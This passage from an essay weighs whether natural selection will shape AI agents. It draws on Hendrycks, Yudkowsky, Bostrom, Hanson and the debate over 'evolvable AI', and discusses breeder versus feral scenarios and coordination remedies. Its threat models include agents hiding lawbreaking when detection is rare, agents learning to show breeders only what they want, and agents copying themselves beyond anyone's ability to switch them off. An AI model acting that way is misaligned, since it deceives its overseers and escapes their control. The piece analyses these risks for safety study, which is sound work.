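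His argument that selection favours selfishness relies partly on the idea that rules limit an agent's options. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. But the extra options help only if they bring in more business than they lose. Suppose that breaking the law raises an agent's business by 5% in a normal year, but half its customers leave whenever they find out. In the long run, the agent falls behind an honest one if customers find out one year in ten, but gets ahead if they find out one year in twenty. The premise that extra options help is plausible where detection is rare, and Ely and Szentes's market model suggests that very small amounts of self-promotion can spread even under close monitoring.

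The second premise depends on how much control people give up. Hendrycks expects them to check their agents less often as months pass without a mistake, because checking costs money and their competitors have stopped doing it. He concedes that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competition that drives this.

### How much selection is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to this style of argument years earlier, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Responding to a claim that selection continues as long as competitors with heritable traits share limited resources, he asked how much selection there would be. Evolution builds complex adaptations only if several conditions hold together for many generations. The entities must replicate, and they must differ substantially in both their traits and how many offspring they leave. The traits must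 keep affecting the number of offspring, and the offspring must inherit them accurately. New entities must also frequently replace a large part of the population.

A gene with a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. It can last that long because cells miscopy only about one letter of DNA in 100 million per generation. Corporations have no comparably accurate way to copy themselves, because much of a firm's character comes from its leading officers, who cannot be copied when it founds a subsidiary. If a firm's descendants lose all resemblance to it after four generations, selection can accumulate over four generations at most.

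Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky considers its contribution small. One can measure this contribution in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A round of selection that keeps one firm in eight supplies three bits, while the people who design a new product or production method supply thousands.

Self-copying nanomachines could inherit their instructions accurately enough for selection to shape them, but might not go through enough generations. If each machine weighs a trillionth of a gram and copies itself every 1,000 seconds, the descendants of a single machine would reach the mass of the Earth after about 132 doublings, or a day and a half. A variant with a 3% advantage that appeared when there were a million machines would by then make up only about one in 36,000 of them.

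A comment below Yudkowsky's essay replies that a dangerous change need not be complex. If nanomachines have a circuit that stops them from replicating after a while, a single error in that circuit can produce a line that never stops. Even if only one machine in a billion has the fault, its descendants outnumber all the others after 30 doublings.

The two claims are compatible. Yudkowsky's conditions apply to building something complex out of random changes, whereas one bit can separate machines with a working shut-off from machines without one. Agents that design their successors supply the complexity themselves, as people do in corporations, and selection only has to choose among the results. Among Hanson's colonists, the fastest of the original types can dominate the frontier without evolving anything new. Bostrom makes a similar point about uploads: even if no new variants arose, some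 people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure, and their copies would multiply.

AI agents also meet more of Yudkowsky's conditions than corporations do, since programs can copy themselves exactly and a generation may take only hours. They are most likely to fail the condition of lasting heredity. If each agent redesigns its successor from scratch, its traits may disappear as quickly as a chief executive's influence over a company.

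### Firms that reorganise themselves

Firms are still useful evidence, because their leaders plan and can redesign the whole organisation. The more often leaders do this well, the more an industry would change through existing firms adapting rather than new firms replacing them.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that replacement matters more than most theories of management assumed. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to reproduce the same structure every day, and the routines it uses to do this also make it hard to change. Selection therefore favours firms with *structural inertia*. A firm that changes a core feature, such as its goals or its main technology, becomes less reliable and again faces a new firm's high risk of failure. In Hannan and Freeman's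 account, firms can still change, but they tend to do so more slowly than their environment.

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the idea in 1993 on 1,011 Finnish newspapers published between 1771 and 1963. They estimated how a newspaper's risk of failure depended on the time since its last change. The risk rose immediately after a major change and then declined over time. The rise was larger for older newspapers, which had more established routines to lose.

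A change can be worth making even if it temporarily raises risk. Suppose that a newspaper normally has a 5% chance of closing each year, and that reorganising raises this to 10% in the first year but lowers it to 4% after that. A reorganised newspaper is less likely to have survived than an unchanged one until the seventh year, and more likely afterwards. A newspaper may have to get through a dangerous period to reach a better design, as an Avida program has to cross a fitness valley.

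The study also could not assign changes at random. Some newspapers may have reorganised because they were already in trouble, which would make change look more dangerous than it is. The later decline in risk fits the theory, but it would also occur if the weakest newspapers closed first.

The evidence from newspapers suggests that planning does not exempt an organisation from selection, and that selection may favour organisations that change less, as in the reduction principle. The comparison with programs is loose, because a newspaper that has dismissed its editors and lost its readers cannot easily go back, whereas an agent can test a new version beside the old one and switch back within seconds. A reorganisation that would be risky for a firm may therefore be much less risky for a program, provided the test reveals any damage.

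### Copying errors and other sources of change

Selection requires differences among successors, and digital copying can nearly eliminate them. Suppose a program stores each bit three times, each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and the program uses the majority value. The result is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which happens about three times in a trillion. A one-gigabyte file has eight billion bits, so about one file in 42 would still contain an error. Storing each bit five times would reduce this to about one file in 12 million.

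Bostrom accepts that such codes could make copying errors negligible. Encrypting the program could add protection, because almost any random change would then destroy it instead of altering it slightly. Yudkowsky considered the same safeguard for nanomachines but noted that faults in the machinery itself might still pass from parent to offspring.

The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. If a bug in the copying software corrupts all the copies of a bit in the same way once in 100 million times, errors are more than 3,000 times as frequent as calculated for three copies, and storing more copies does not help.

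Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, makes the broader objection that copying is only one way for an agent to change. An agent also changes when it learns from data, when people or other machines replace its hardware, and when its surroundings affect what the same code does. An error-correcting code works by comparing copies of something that already exists, so it cannot detect whether a newly learned skill is a mistake. Ellen concludes that no control system could catch all such changes, and that the ones that help the machines persist would accumulate.

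Bostrom concedes much of this. He expects unforeseen variants to arise when uploads combine mental modules in new ways, add abilities or grow up. Preventing them all might require a static society that bans experiments and enhancement, which he considers undesirable in itself.

A change matters to selection only if successors inherit it and it affects how many of them there are. A bad habit that an agent records in notes for its successors can affect a whole lineage, whereas a worn-out memory chip affects one machine. Small advantages also spread slowly. A habit that brings 0.1% more successors per generation becomes only 2.7 times as common, relative to its alternative, in 1,000 generations. Operators could keep such a habit rare, without ever detecting it, by restoring all agents from a stored original once every 1,000 generations. But the agents would also lose everything useful they had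 learned, and restoring their code would not undo what they had done to their surroundings.

Error-correcting codes therefore refute the argument that digital agents must evolve because no copy is perfect, but agents that keep what they learn can still produce new variants. Ellen's stronger conclusion, that harmful changes will accumulate whatever people do, requires an estimate of how quickly those changes spread compared with how quickly people or other agents can remove them.

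Bostrom suggests a compromise that he calls a "safety pact". Before modifying itself, an agent gives a trusted copy the power to reverse the change within a set period if the copy disapproves of the result. This protects against changes that the copy can recognise as bad, including many that no error-correcting code would detect. But if the agent's judgement is already faulty, the copy would share the fault.

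### Breeders and ecosystems

Even when agents vary and inherit traits, the outcome depends on who selects them. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development may meet the minimal definition of natural selection but have little in common with evolution in the wild. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. It becomes less Darwinian, and more like domestication, the more it is directed by intelligent agents with foresight. Farmers got docile herds by breeding from docile animals for thousands of years. Companies can likewise keep the AI systems that obey and discard the others, and even a ruthless market may reward companies for doing so. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

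Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry disputed the more reassuring part of this view in an April 2026 *PNAS* paper on "evolvable AI". They distinguish a *breeder* scenario, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem* scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral.

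The paper's abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes a trend towards open-ended evolution, with examples such as agents that reward or deploy themselves. Müller and his colleagues interpret the trend as a possible "major transition", a change in what kinds of thing evolve. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), there have been seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years. The paper proposes controls on replication, rules that treat variants of a model like genetic material, and selection pressures against deceptive systems.

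Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous and mainly disagree about how close it is. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a commentary in *PNAS* that it is further off than the paper suggests. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle is a reason to adopt cost-effective safeguards early, but it does not show that the danger is near.

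The comparison with farming also has limits. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutions behind the *PNAS* paper, warns that people will probably select AI systems for greater cognitive capacity, which may weaken human control. Farmers never needed their cattle to plan well. An agent that can plan its descendants may also learn what the breeder is looking for and provide only that. Hanson makes this point about governments that decide who may reproduce. If present systems want "nothing much", as Boudry thinks in *What Does AI Want?*, they have no reason to do this. But selection can still favour behaviour that pleases the breeder, as it did in dogs, even if the agents want nothing.

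Breeders also compete with one another. A company may prefer a cautious agent and still replace it with a less cautious one if its customers would otherwise go to a rival. People make every decision in such a market, but companies that make unprofitable decisions may not survive. Whether domestication produces docile agents therefore depends on whether buyers want docility and can recognise it.

### Who chooses successors now

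The experiments in the previous section are breeder scenarios. Agents wrote the changes to their successors' code, but people chose the tests and the rules for which agents to keep, and the companies that trained the language models decided when to release them. The *PNAS* paper gives more examples, in which developers breed prompts or whole models through repeated variation and selection. Boudry points out that people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage in these cases too.

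People often exercise this control through a rule that a program applies, instead of approving each successor themselves. They can change the rule or stop the program, but until they do, the rule may reward something they did not foresee.

There are many possible steps between such a system and an open ecosystem. People could let agents start successors without approval, then choose their own tests, and later buy computing power with what they earn. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a system is evolvable enough to require special controls. They would assess the whole system around a model as well as the model. This seems right for agents like those in the experiments, which can change a great deal while the language model stays the same.

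### Ending the competition

If selection depends on competition, agreements to limit competition could weaken it. Bostrom argues that in the long run only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of powers or even a moral code widespread enough to enforce itself. A singleton could tax the more efficient agents rather than ban them. In the earlier example, in which conscious uploads increase their wealth by 1% a year and their rivals by 3%, a yearly tax of about 2% on the rivals' wealth would keep the two groups' shares constant.

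A single country could not protect its way of life like this for long. If 99 out of 100 equally rich countries held their growth to 1% a year and the last one grew by 3%, it would be as rich as all the others together after the same 234 years. Selection would then be acting on countries instead of individuals. The others could prevent this without the last country's consent if they were able to impose penalties that cut its growth by at least two percentage points. So an agreement to limit growth does not have to be unanimous, but its members need enough power to penalize countries that don't join.

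The researcher Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. His past example is the rise of agriculture, which spread through competition without anyone having chosen it. But he does not think such a future is inevitable. A world government or strong coordination among the main powers could end the competition, and a lasting advantage for defenders could make it much less important. Hanson's settled stars illustrate the last possibility, because colonists who can defend what they have do not need to keep up with the fastest.

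Each remedy has dangers. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could become a permanent global dictatorship. Hanson thinks the only way to avoid descendants who mainly value reproduction is to stop or greatly slow evolution. He thinks this would do more harm than good, because a civilisation that clings to its old values might slowly decay. Bostrom's singleton could allow more change than Hanson's remedy, since it could permit experiments and intervene only when one threatened its basic rules.

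Coordination also depends on timing. Hanson's colonists can coordinate while the centre can still catch up with anyone who breaks the rules. Once enough of them have left at high speed, neither threats nor rewards can reach them. For software, the equivalent point would come when agents could keep copying themselves on computers that no party to an agreement could find or switch off.
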